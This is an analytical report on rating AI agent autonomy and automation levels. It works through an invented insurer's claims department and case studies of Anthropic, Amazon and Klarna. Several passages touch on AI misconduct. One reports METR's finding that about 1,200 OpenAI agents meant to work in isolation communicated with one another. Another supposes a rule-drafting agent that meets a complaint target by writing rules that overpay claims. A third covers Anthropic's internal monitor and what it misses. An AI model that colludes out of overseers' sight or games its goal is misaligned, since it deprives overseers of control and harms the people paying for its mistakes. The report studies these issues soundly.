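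The framework rates an agent as high risk if it has a single score of 3, and as at least medium risk if it has a single 2, however good its other scores are. In telecom ratings, by contrast, good scores can offset a bad one. The framework also calculates an average, but under its published rules this average never changes the tier.

In Liu and colleagues' examples, a decision aid at autonomy level 1 or 2 falls in the high tier because it uses regulated data. Only level 5 determines the tier by itself.

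The scoring can also go badly wrong. In an example profile, Liu and colleagues rate agents that handle payments and claims as level 3 and medium risk. They give these agents a 1 for authority to act, which the rubric defines as read-only or advisory, while full authority to execute transactions scores 3. Under the rubric, an agent that pays the insurer's claims is therefore high risk and should have outside validation, but under the example profile, a kill switch and better monitoring might be enough. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring is subjective and captures an agent only at one moment, and they recommend reassessing the agent after any significant change.

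### What users let agents do

Formal permissions may differ from what people allow in practice. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examined how customers use the company's Claude AI models, including through its programming agent, Claude Code.

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. Among those with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops.

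Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This shift is usually described as moving from "in the loop" to "on the loop." Other possible explanations are that experienced users attempt harder work, or that people who distrust the agent leave before they reach 750 sessions. Interruptions also don't always correct errors. In 17 percent of them the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user already had enough help to go on alone.

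Agents also hand work back on their own. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on the most complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

How long an agent works without interruption depends heavily on which sessions one counts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. A vendor could accurately advertise either number, but neither measures how long an agent could safely work on a claim for the insurer.

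Anthropic also sampled 998,481 single actions by agents that its business customers had built. About 73 percent appeared to have some human involvement, and 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible. Claude classified the actions, and checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so 73 percent is an upper bound. A low percentage of irreversible actions can still affect every task. If an agent took 125 actions to settle each claim and only the last, a payment, was irreversible, 0.8 percent of its actions would be irreversible, but every claim would include one.

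Nearly half of the sampled actions were in software engineering, where people can run the code to see whether it works. Anthropic expects that trust may grow more slowly in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Claims handling is closer to those fields. Anthropic also advises regulators against requiring approval of every action. This advice suits its interests as a company that sells agents, but the evidence on careless approval gives it some support.

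### What it means for Claude to "lead"

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development (R&D) Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, running from AL0 to AL5. These four levels matter most for the published figures:

- At AL0, AI takes no part.
- At AL3, AI collaborates. It can do large parts of a task under close human direction.
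- At AL4, AI "leads". It can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- At AL5, AI finds a problem, decides what to do, develops and tests a solution, and puts it into use with nobody in the loop.

Claude led less than 1 percent of the work in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Under the definition of "leads", a person remains as supervisor, but it is unclear whether the result takes effect before she has reviewed it. AL4 could therefore require her approval or only give her a veto.

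A different measure, the share of merged code written by Claude, gives a much larger number, more than 80 percent at Anthropic as of May 2026, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. An agent can write all the code for a task that a person has specified in detail. The document describes how employees advance from specified tasks to goals, and then to choosing which problems are worth working on. The share of code counts the writing at all of these stages, so it is weak evidence of who made the choices.

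The index relies on internal records such as Slack messages, and Anthropic used its own models to rate them. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work. A model might give Claude too much credit, or staff might have written more about their agents in August than in February. Anthropic could estimate the first error by having the people who did the work rate a random sample without seeing the model's ratings. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give outside evaluators access to internal systems and data, and that they will monitor metrics such as these.

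Mint also gives figures on supervision. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor examined more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A separate system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of those reached a person. As with any exception queue, these counts leave out the harmful actions that the monitor let through.

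### Evidence from outside the vendors

Anthropic concedes in a post on independent research that AI companies' published analyses often answer the companies' own questions. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic for an outside study of its R&D. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's estimate that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing R&D. This is consistent with a large rise in AI-led work, but METR estimated speed, so its result can't confirm a share of 26 percent. Anthropic also removed some of the key evidence from the public version of the study.

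Adoption figures can't test ExxonMobil's forecast that most uses will stay at A3 or below. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025, but this figure doesn't show which agents needed approval. Surveys that ask firms whether they use agents have the same weakness, since a firm whose agents only draft replies and one whose agents pay suppliers could both answer yes.

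### What would show a rating to be wrong

The scales rate different things, so the evidence against a rating differs too.

| Scale | What it rates | Evidence against a rating |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues' roles | A product, with its tools and environment | Users need to help more than the role allows, or the agent acts where it should have asked |
| ExxonMobil's capability levels | A whole system's ability | The system fails at tasks that define its level |
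| ExxonMobil's permission levels | A permission | The log contains an action outside the permission |
| ARC's tiers | A particular use of an agent | A second assessor reaches another tier, or harm arises from something that scored 1 |
| Anthropic's usage data | A session, a turn or a single action | Customers' own records show more or less human review |
| R&D Automation Index | A function | People who did the work rate a sample differently |

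A permission can't be false, but an agent can breach it, or the firm can discover that granting it was unwise. If the insurer's agent stays within A3 and still overpays a tenth of the garages, the log will still show that it is complying. The insurer therefore has to test the reason for the permission as well as the agent's compliance with it.

The insurer could write that reason next to each rating, along with a result that would end the permission. For payments under $1,000, the entry might read: "A3, because garages refund mistakes. Withdraw if they return fewer than 90 of the next 100 overpayments within a month." The audits already find some overpayments, and planted errors would be of little use here because no garage receives the money. But if audits find only two or three overpayments a month, finding 100 would take nearly three years at best. It would be better to set the limit at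 two unpaid refunds in the first ten, and to ask the garages for a trial refund before the agent sends its first payment.

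## Why scales built for one operator fail to describe many people and agents

A permission such as A3 covers one agent doing one kind of work. The insurer's department has a program that pays claims, another that looks for fraud, eight handlers who share the exceptions, audits, refusals and calls, and a manager who writes the rules. Critics objected to levels of automation long before anyone tried to apply them to such a group. Most of their objections concern a single operator, but several are stronger when more people and machines are involved.

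### The case against levels

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, Dekker and Woods (2002) criticized the belief that a machine can replace a person in a task and leave everything else unchanged. MABA-MABA, a nickname for the Fitts list, stands for "men are better at, machines are better at". Dekker and Woods argued that dividing work by "who does what" cannot succeed because the real effects of automation are qualitative, as people change how they work and have to adapt their skills.

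In the insurer's level 4 arrangement, the program does 14 minutes of work that the handler used to do on each claim, but the handler now spends two minutes checking what the program found. For 500 claims a day, this checking takes nearly 17 hours, almost three handlers' time, on a job that did not exist before. "Level 4" means that the program suggests an amount and does not account for the new job of checking.

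Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask instead, "How do we make them get along together?" *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types* draws the same contrast and adds that the levels view focuses on one person paired with one automated system, such as a driver and a car.

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) came to a similar view from military practice. The board advises the US Secretary of Defense. Its task force reviewed many studies of levels that the Pentagon had funded, and recommended abandoning levels for these reasons:

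- They draw attention to the computer and away from how it works with its operator.
- They suggest that a vehicle has one level for a whole mission, although it performs many functions at once and each can divide the work differently.
- The armed services had turned them into development plans, with levels as milestones. The task force blamed these plans for brittle designs that needed extra staff to fill the gaps.

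The task force proposed examining who uses each design at each rank, how the division of work changes during a mission, and what trade-offs the design involves. One such trade-off is that an algorithm that finds the best plan in expected conditions may perform poorly in unexpected ones.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues objected in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that even methods that shift work back and forth during use have levels as their benchmark. They wanted to start from interdependence, the ways people and machines rely on one another in joint work.

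The critics' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Woods, Johnson and Bradshaw all co-wrote *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, an article that the board's report prompted. Users' experience is more independent evidence. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a 2013 report for the FAA about several airlines that wrote fixed levels into their policies for pilots. A pilot can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately, in combinations that do not fit a single sequence of levels. After some experience, the airlines revised their policies and let pilots choose a suitable combination. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a software architect asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes.

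Ben Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* treats automation and human control as two separate axes. In its examples, an airbag is high on automation and low on control because nobody has time to intervene. Playing the piano is the reverse. A surgical robot that lets a surgeon cut more precisely is high on both.

At the insurer, whether high automation and high human control can coexist depends on whose control one means. If any handler could see the reason for a payment, suspend the rule behind it and get the money back from the garage, the department would be high on both axes. But handlers could not use that control on all 450 automatic claims without 25 people to read them. The manager controls thousands of claims through her rules, while each handler controls fewer than before. Shneiderman's second axis represents only one human, as does the scale he wanted to replace.

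He also rejects the idea that computers are teammates, which he attributes to Johnson and others. The insurer doesn't have to settle that argument, because it can depend on a program without considering it a teammate.

### What the defenders reply

Thomas Sheridan replies that he never meant the scale as a design guide. Canellas and Haga (2020) report that he cited the US road safety agency's categories for automated vehicles as an example of levels that did not suit their context. The Defense Science Board partly agrees with him, and blames those who used a vocabulary as a development plan.

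This defense is fair for the 1978 scale but not for the 2000 model, which came with a design procedure. Even if a scale is only a vocabulary, it can lack terms for what someone needs to describe.

Christopher Wickens and Mica Endsley go further and claim that the amount of automation helps predict how people will perform. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), Wickens argued that simplifying parts of his model and elaborating others could answer doubts about its use in design. He had already written, in his part of *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013), that the trade-off behind the lumberjack effect was far from inevitable. A 2010 study of his had found that more automation could improve routine performance without necessarily harming the response to failure, and he suggested training for unexpected events as one safeguard. The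 prediction therefore had known exceptions before Jamieson and Skraaning disputed it.

Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* describes an "automation conundrum" in which the more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its human overseers are to know what is going on and be able to take over. Her slides, *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, present the level of automation as one of several choices a designer makes.

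David Kaber reviewed criticisms of levels of automation, including one, reported by EE World Online, that levels do not address the right design question. He still kept them, partly because designers have nothing better. Jamieson and Skraaning thought this was a poor reason to keep a model that predicts badly. They also doubted that researchers would ever collect enough performance data to predict how people will do with each new design.

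Even if Wickens and Endsley are right, they predict the attention, workload and memory of one person. The insurer can apply their findings to each handler and the program on her screen, but a department has no single attention span, and its failures may arise between people who are each doing their jobs well.

### Nobody holds the whole decision

For the car door claim, it is hard to say who "the human" in the ten-level scale is. Months earlier, the manager had decided that doors under $1,000 need no inspection. Suppose that on Monday the policyholder tells a handler by phone that the door already had a dent, and the handler notes this in the call log. On Tuesday the fraud program clears the garage. On Wednesday another handler approves the $900 from a file that does not include the call log.

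The approval on Wednesday is correctly rated at level 5. But the woman who could refuse the payment did not know about the dent, and reading more carefully that day would not have helped her. Another woman knew about the dent but had no reason to think that anyone was about to pay.

The Defense Science Board reported that the military had expected to keep about 20 drone patrols in the air, but demand rose to 85, around the clock. The board found that it was not uncommon for 170 people to support one patrol. Rating the autopilot's level of automation leaves out nearly all of them.

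Jamieson and Skraaning ran into a related problem while working on designs for highly automated nuclear plants. They found no useful guidance in the research on levels of automation about whether a crew should deal with many automated agents one by one or with a single agent that represents the others. They also found none on whether one operator should communicate with an agent privately or in view of the whole crew.

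The program is at level 5 whether it asks the approver privately if the photograph looks right or asks in a channel that all eight handlers read. That choice could have changed the car door payment, because Monday's handler would have had a chance to mention the old dent in the channel. With 20 such questions a day and half a minute for each handler to read one, the channel takes 80 minutes of staff time a day, or about $67.

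### Four approvals and 96 percent of claims unchanged

The levels of individual steps also don't combine into a level for the whole process. Suppose the insurer splits the work among four programs, which collect the documents, check coverage, set the amount and prepare the payment. A handler must approve each program's result before the claim moves on. Every step is nominally at level 5, and each handler changes 1 percent of the results she reviews.

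share of claims that nobody changes = 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.961

About 480 of the day's 500 claims therefore pass exactly as the machines decided. The multiplication assumes that the approvers act independently, but without that assumption the share would still only range from 96 percent, if no two approvers ever changed the same claim, to 99 percent, if they always changed the same ones.

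A director who reads that four people approve every claim would probably overestimate how much those people influence the decisions. At two minutes per approval, the four steps take 67 hours of staff time a day, which requires 12 handlers and costs $900,000 a year. The approvals change at most 20 claims a day, at a cost of about $180 per changed claim.

Approvers could reasonably make few changes if the programs made few mistakes, so the insurer also needs to know what errors the approvers miss. Suppose ten claims a day contain an error, and each approver would catch 40 percent of the errors that reach her. If the four catch errors independently, together they miss 13 percent (0.6⁴), or about one error a day. If they all rely on the same incomplete file, they may all miss the same errors, and six a day would get through. The policy would list four approvals at level 5 in both cases.

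Rating the whole chain at the level of its least automated step shows whether a claim can go through without a person, but not what that person has approved. If three steps are at level 8 and one is at level 5, no claim can go through while the approver is away. But if her step is collecting documents, she has confirmed only that the bill and the policy are in the file. The insurer could truthfully say that a person approves every claim before payment, although nobody has approved an amount.

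### Machines that supervise machines

The ten-level scale has no level for one machine checking another. Suppose the payment program proposes a $900 payment, which goes out only if the fraud program approves it. If a handler approved it instead, this would be level 5. But the handlers find out about the payment only if they look it up, so for them it is level 8. That rating describes the handlers' role accurately, but it would be the same without the fraud program.

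How much protection the second program adds depends on whether it tends to miss the same errors as the first. In the earlier example, the payment program made ten errors a day and flagged seven of them. Suppose the insurer adds a checking program that also catches 70 percent of errors. If its misses are unrelated to the first program's, it catches about two of the remaining three, and roughly one error a day gets through. If both programs read the same bad scan or were trained on the same old claims, the checking program may catch none of the three.

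The insurer can test whether the two programs fail independently by planting 100 errors. The first program should miss about 30. If the checker misses nine of those 30, the two programs fail independently. If it misses 28, it mostly repeats the first program's mistakes.

Agents can also do things together that none of them does alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation but communicated with one another. Rating each agent separately could not have revealed this communication.

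Two agents are enough to cause a failure, even without a hidden channel. Suppose the insurer's document agent writes "checked" in the notes field when it has confirmed that a bill is legible. The payment agent reads the notes and takes "checked" to mean that the price was approved. Both agents stay within their permissions, and an assessor who tested them separately would find nothing wrong.

### Authority in rules and goals

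The Defense Science Board points out that an autonomous system's software contains the limits of what people have delegated to it. At the insurer, whoever sets those limits decides more than anyone who handles a claim.

Suppose the program pays claims under $1,000 at level 8. It pays 300 a day, averaging $600 each, for a total of $180,000. The manager then raises the limit to $2,000, which adds 100 claims a day averaging $1,400, or $140,000. This moves 25,000 claims and $35 million a year from the handlers to the program, but the entry in the insurer's list of ratings is still "payments within the limit: level 8".

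The insurer should rate the manager's choice as a decision of its own, because otherwise its most important decision is missing from the list. The manager decides and the computer carries it out, which is level 1 in the 1978 wording. But the list would then show a level 1 and a level 8 as separate entries, without indicating that the level 1 decision determines how much the level 8 entry covers.

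The mistake can also be in the goal, even when the manager sets it by hand. Suppose an agent drafts the payment rules, and the manager gives it the goal of keeping complaints below 1 percent. She approves each draft, so rule-making is at level 5. Policyholders rarely complain about receiving too much, so the agent can meet the goal with rules that overpay. Each rule may look reasonable by itself, and the manager, who has formal authority over all of them, may not notice that they are raising payments until she compares this year's average payment with last year's.

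### Dependence at a fixed level

Suppose the insurer chose level 4 and kept it for five years, with 12 handlers throughout. On the first day, all 12 have settled claims by hand. If a fifth of the staff leave each year and their replacements have worked only with the program, about four of the original handlers remain after five years (12 × 0.8⁵). If the program then stops and the newer handlers need 30 minutes for a manual claim, the department can settle 168 claims a day, compared with 216 if it had stopped on the first day, even though the level and the number of handlers are the same.

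The conundrum Endsley describes would add to this, because a program can become more reliable without changing its level. At an error rate of 2 percent, each of the 12 handlers gets a wrong suggestion almost every day. If the rate falls to 0.5 percent, she gets one about once a week and has less reason to expect it.

Dependence also builds up outside the department. Garages start sending their bills in the program's format. The insurer lets the license for its old claims screens lapse and promises policyholders an answer within an hour. The Defense Science Board saw the same thing with drones. New capabilities encouraged commanders to set goals close to the system's limits, which left less room for surprises.

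Growing dependence on the program isn't always a mistake, since a firm may have good reason to let a skill lapse. But directors who have seen "level 4" in every annual report for five years would have no reason to ask whether the firm could still do without the program.

### An interdependence analysis of the department

Johnson and colleagues' alternative starts with who relies on whom. Interdependence analysis, the method that developed from their approach, looks for three properties in each relationship:

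- *Observability:* one party can see what the other is doing and what state it is in.
- *Predictability:* one party can anticipate what the other will do well enough to plan around it.
- *Directability:* one party can change what the other does, for example by correcting or stopping it.

For the insurer, a short version might cover the payment program, the fraud program, the handlers, the manager and the software supplier. The table gives four of the relationships, with invented findings.

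| Who relies on whom | Observability | Predictability | Directability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handlers on the payment program, for a complete file | Poor: the screen does not list the documents it left out | Fair: it usually leaves out emails and call logs | Good: a handler can open the archive |
| Payment program on the fraud program, for clearance | Poor: no reply looks the same as "no fraud found" | Fair: replies normally take a few seconds | Poor: it cannot request a second check |
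| Manager on the handlers, for news of bad rules | Fair: she reads their notes once a month | Poor: busy handlers write no notes | Good: she can ask for a weekly list |
| Handlers on the manager, for warning of new rules | Poor: new rules take effect without notice | Fair: most changes come on the first of the month | Fair: a handler can suspend a rule for a day |

The second row contains the most urgent fault. If the fraud program stops for half a day, the payment program treats the lack of a reply as clearance and pays about 225 claims, worth around $225,000, without a fraud check. Both programs still work as designed, and their automation levels do not change. A single setting can fix the fault by making the payment program wait when it gets no reply. An analyst can find this fault by asking what happens if a machine, and not only a person, does nothing.

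The first row would have helped with the old dent, because the approver would have known that a call log existed. The fourth is easy to fix by emailing the handlers before each change.

The analysis would not, however, have produced the figure of 96 percent, which requires records of what the approvers changed. It shows that handlers can suspend a rule, but not whether the goal behind the rule is sensible. It also describes only one moment, so the insurer would have to repeat it and compare the results to notice growing dependence.

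Assigning a level to a decision takes a few minutes, but analyzing how five parties rely on one another takes much longer. Each party can rely on the other four, which makes 20 one-way relationships, and recording three properties for each relationship makes 60 entries. If two experienced people spend half an hour on each entry, the analysis costs $3,000, or $12,000 a year if the insurer repeats it every quarter.

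The cost rises steeply with the number of parties. Ten parties have 90 relationships, so a single analysis costs $13,500. Sixty AI agents, listed individually, have 3,540 relationships among themselves, which would cost $531,000 to analyze. To avoid that cost, the insurer would have to treat all agents of one type as a single party, and the analysis would then omit what those agents pass to one another.

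"Poor", "fair" and "good" are also only ranks, so averaging them would be as meaningless as averaging levels, and the insurer can't use them to compare itself with a competitor. The ratings depend on who fills in the table. The manager may believe that her handlers know about every new rule, when they actually learn of the changes from policyholders' complaints. Having the two sides of each relationship fill in the row separately would show where they disagree, and those rows are a good place to start.

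## Assessing a whole function, with two documented handovers

An interdependence analysis with 60 entries is useful to the people who run a department, but directors are unlikely to read it every quarter. A single level is quick to read but leaves out most of what directors need. The insurer could instead keep a one-page record with seven entries, each backed by a document or a measurement.

| Entry | Evidence | The insurer's entry |
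|---|---|---|
| Boundary of the function | A list of everything the staff did before the handover, with the present owner of each item | Payments, refusals, audits and calls. Nobody now owns the job of noticing that a garage's bills are rising |
| Share of cases and money at each effective level | Timestamps and claimed amounts in the decision log | Level 7: 86 percent of claims, 30 percent of the money. Level 5 or below: the rest |
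| Four-function profile | A walk through sample cases, including documents that the program left out | High at every stage for automatic payments, manual decisions for exceptions |
| Who may change rules and goals | The list of people who can edit the rules, the log of changes and the supplier's contract | The manager changes rules, any handler can suspend one for a day, and the directors set goals |
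| Exception capacity | Cases per day, minutes per case and hours on duty | Eight handlers, 87 percent busy, with time for at most 12 more exceptions a day |
| Tested manual recovery | The result and date of the last rehearsal with the program off | 144 claims a day, or 29 percent |
| How to reverse the handover | A plan with prices, notice periods and training times | 20 more handlers at $1.5 million a year, each with about six months of training |

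The second entry weights claims by the amount claimed. It assumes that the program makes 430 payments a day by itself and that people decide the 20 proposed refusals and the 50 exceptions.

Manual recovery, which means getting through an outage of days or weeks, is easy to confuse with reversal, which means taking the work back for good. A contract with an outside claims firm might provide for recovery but not reversal. The insurer might also be able to rebuild its department in a year and still have no way to pay urgent claims during an outage.

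Every entry needs a date and the name of whoever supplied the figure. Anything nobody has measured should be marked "unknown", because a reader may take an empty box to mean there is no problem. The insurer can fill all seven entries only because its figures are invented, and real companies publish much less.

### Amazon's retail buying

Amazon's vendor managers used to decide how much of a supplier's product to buy, which warehouses should hold it and what to pay. Under a program called Hands off the Wheel, software took over most of this work. Amazon's own account is mainly Amazon Science's *Solving some of the largest, most complex operations problems*. The main outside accounts are the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018), which is a Bloomberg report, and TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from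 a book by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz. Both quote the same two former employees, Elaine Kwon and Neil Ackerman, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

| Entry | Amazon's statements | Outside reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | What to buy, how much and where to store it | Also pricing and part of the negotiation with suppliers |
| Shares by level | Some categories "100% automated" from about 2014. Share of money unknown | High targets for hands-off work. Results unknown |
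| Profile | Software forecasts demand and chooses quantities | Automation assists or replaces people in forecasting, pricing and purchasing. People correct the data |
| Rules and goals | A high-level meeting chose full automation. Who edits the ordering rules is unknown | Senior managers set the targets, and category managers approve some interventions |
| Exception capacity | Hundreds of people answer questions about automated decisions. Queue unknown | One category went from 12 people to three |
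| Manual recovery | Unknown | Unknown |
| Reversal | Amazon replaced one automated system with another between 2016 and 2020. Return to manual buying unknown | Unknown |

At first, managers could easily override the software. Amazon's trials started with media products and ran for several months. The company randomly assigned some products to the algorithms and left others under traditional management. According to Amazon Science, people changed the algorithms' decisions only a small percentage of the time. The Los Angeles Times gives an example of a good reason to intervene. If a brand told its vendor manager about a coming advertising campaign, the manager would raise the order to meet demand that the algorithm had not forecast.

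A parallel effort to improve the forecasts, known inside the company as Project Yoda, began in 2012. For some time it only advised managers, by showing predictions in the tools they used to place orders. In 2015 it became Hands off the Wheel. According to TheWrap, senior managers soon set high targets for the share of work that staff should leave entirely to the system. A manager who wanted to change an order had to justify the change and sometimes needed a category manager's approval. Kwon recalled that management told buyers to stop working out holiday orders themselves.

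None of the three accounts shows that Amazon removed overrides everywhere. Amazon says some categories became fully automated around 2014, yet Kantrowitz describes manual interventions after 2015. The categories may have been automated at different times, or Amazon may have called a category fully automated once software placed every order by default, even if people still changed a few. Other companies' coverage figures are just as ambiguous. *DeepStock* (2026) reports that an algorithm manages replenishment for 100 percent of the products Alibaba sells on its own consumer platform, but that figure doesn't measure how often people change the algorithm's orders.

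The low override rate in the trials is fairly good evidence for the software, because overriding was easy and Amazon had a comparison group. A low rate after 2015 would be much weaker evidence, because managers by then had targets for leaving the software alone and had to defend any change they made.

Managers could also influence orders without overriding them. TheWrap's *Instead of mass firings, the company assigned displaced workers*, a second excerpt from Kantrowitz's book, quotes Ralf Herbrich, then Amazon's director of machine learning, on how managers' work shifted from deciding how many units to buy to correcting the algorithm's input data. Herbrich once ordered a review because the system was failing to forecast demand for white socks. Amazon turned out to have 58,000 color categories, many of them misspellings or variant spellings, and the forecasts recovered once staff had standardized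 them. An override rate would not include that correction, though it changed orders for many products at once.

On the ten-level scale, an order that goes out unless a manager stops it is at level 6, whether she can stop it with a click, has to write a justification or must ask her boss. A single level would therefore have missed the main change in the managers' authority after 2015. Even level 6 is a guess, since it isn't clear from the public accounts whether managers had a chance to see each order before it went out.

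### What happened to the managers

Amazon (2020) says the purpose was to automate tasks and reassign people to building new products, not to eliminate jobs. The post introduces an article by Kantrowitz, so it does not independently confirm the book.

Kantrowitz found on LinkedIn that many former vendor managers had become product or program managers at Amazon, jobs developing new products and running projects. An anonymous former vendor manager said the same of nearly everyone he had known in retail, and knew of categories whose staff had shrunk from 12 people to three in two years. These accounts are decent evidence that many people found other work at Amazon, but they don't show what share did. The Los Angeles Times also reported departures, reassignments and a rare round of layoffs in 2018, but didn't say how many of the lost jobs were due to the buying software.

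Some of the managers' work went to other companies instead of to software. From about 2016, suppliers who wanted to offer a short-term "lightning deal" entered it in an online portal, which determined whether Amazon would take the deal and for how many units. Independent sellers' sales were also growing faster than Amazon's own retail sales, and overtook them in value in 2015. Those sellers choose their own products, quantities and prices. If the retail team shrank partly because shoppers bought from independent sellers, its smaller size overstates what the software replaced. The boundary entry is meant to catch this by recording who now does each part of the old job.

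New work also appeared. Salal Humair, a vice president in the responsible unit, said that hundreds of people answer questions from sellers and others about automated decisions, such as why a product's stock has changed, and that each question can take hundreds of hours to answer. A count of the staff who handle exceptions should include these people, but a level of automation assigned to ordering would not reflect them. More complex software could add to their work. Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Inventory Management*, describe an ordering policy that software learned by trial and error in a simulator built from past data, and that did better than standard methods in simulations and in real deployments. Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025), in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, built known properties of good ordering policies into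 such software, partly to make its decisions easier to interpret.

### Replacing the software instead of going back

A return to manual buying is hard to imagine. Herbrich said that 20 years earlier a vendor manager could handle a few hundred products, though an Amazon spokesperson warned that the numbers were only an example. At 500 products per manager, the 20 million products Herbrich mentioned would require 40,000 managers.

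However, Amazon has replaced the software. According to Amazon Science's *The evolution of Amazon’s inventory planning system*, the company saw by 2016 that its first automated system, designed for two-day delivery from any warehouse, would not suit same-day delivery. Between 2018 and 2020, it tested a new system in three experiments on live operations. The first experiment reduced costs. In the second, most things did not work as expected, and the team fixed the faults before the third. The new system went live in 2020, and Inside Retail (2025) reports that the same unit still provides the systems for buying and placing stock worldwide.

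This is useful evidence for the seventh entry because it shows that Amazon could replace an automated system that no longer suited it, given four years and a large team of scientists. It has no bearing on the sixth entry, since a planned replacement doesn't show what buyers would do if the current system suddenly stopped working.

### Klarna's customer service

Klarna is a Swedish bank and payments company best known for letting shoppers pay in installments. In February 2024 it announced results from the first month of an AI assistant that answers customers' questions in chat. OpenAI, whose technology the assistant uses, repeats the main claims:

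- The assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats.
- It did the work of 700 full-time agents.
- Customers were as satisfied with it as with people.
- Repeat inquiries fell by 25 percent.
- Customers resolved their problems in under two minutes instead of 11.
- Klarna expected a $40 million improvement in profit in 2024.

The figure of 700 agents depends on an assumption that isn't in the list. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million conversations take about 422,000 hours. Handling them in a month would take about 2,600 agents, each working 160 hours and taking one chat at a time. Agents may have handled about four chats at once, the 11 minutes may have included waiting, or many of the conversations may have been trivial. Any of these would make 700 plausible, but Klarna calculated that figure rather than counting people who left.

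The two-thirds figure is the share of chats that the assistant took part in. It would equal the straight-through rate only if the assistant never passed a conversation to a person. It also counts a question about a delivery date the same as a dispute over a large debt. The satisfaction scores are hard to compare if people handled the more difficult chats. Repeat inquiries fall when answers solve customers' problems, but also when customers give up.

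In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Mezha's *Шведська фінтех-компанія Klarna заявляла, що ШІ замінить службу підтримки*, a Ukrainian report on the interview, describes a trial in which support agents work remotely and log in when needed. Klarna hoped to recruit students, people in rural areas and keen users of its app. It wanted customers to know they could always reach a person.

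The trial had only two agents when many people took it as a reversal, and Klarna still expected its total staff to fall from about 3,000 to 2,500 within a year. The assistant also kept taking on more work. CXM (2025) reports that Siemiatkowski told investors in November that the assistant did the work of more than 853 agents and had saved about $60 million. A company can automate more routine chats while hiring people for the rest.

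### Klarna's position in 2026

Klarna (2026) reported in February that it had 49 percent fewer employees than at the end of 2022 and revenue of $1.24 million per employee. Both figures cover the whole company, so neither measures the assistant's effect on customer service. Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030* dates the freeze on most hiring outside engineering to 2023, before the assistant launched, and gives Siemiatkowski's estimate that about 20 percent of staff leave each year. If nobody replaced them, those departures alone would reduce the workforce by 49 percent in three years (1 − 0.8³), although Klarna also had layoffs. A headcount would also omit support agents employed by contractors.

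International Business Times UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire*, from July 2026, reports that Klarna has resumed recruiting support staff for complex cases, but doesn't give a number. In November, Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* announced a personal assistant for shopping, returns and bookings, called the "Klarna AI-assistant". It is a separate product, so figures from 2024 and later ones may describe different assistants.

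| Entry | On record | Whose word it is | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Customer service chats in 23 markets | Klarna, through OpenAI | Whether the figures include calls and emails |
| Shares by level | Two-thirds of chats in the first month | Klarna, through OpenAI | Chats passed on to people, share of money, any share for 2026 |
| Profile | Answers questions and helps with refunds and returns | OpenAI | Which refunds the assistant can grant by itself |
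| Rules and goals | The board sets strategy and risk limits, and the chief executive runs the business | Klarna | Who edits the assistant's instructions |
| Exception capacity | Two agents in a trial in 2025, recruiting again by 2026 | Chief executive and press | Number of agents, waiting times, minutes per difficult chat |
| Manual recovery | Nothing | Nobody | Everything |
| Reversal | A partial return to hiring | Chief executive and press | Cost, speed and number of people |

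The fourth entry comes from Klarna's *Annual Report 2025*, which also states that the Swedish financial regulator supervises the bank, so formal authority over goals is clear. The change in 2025 was largely a shift in goal, from saving money toward better service, and Siemiatkowski could announce it without changing the assistant's authority.

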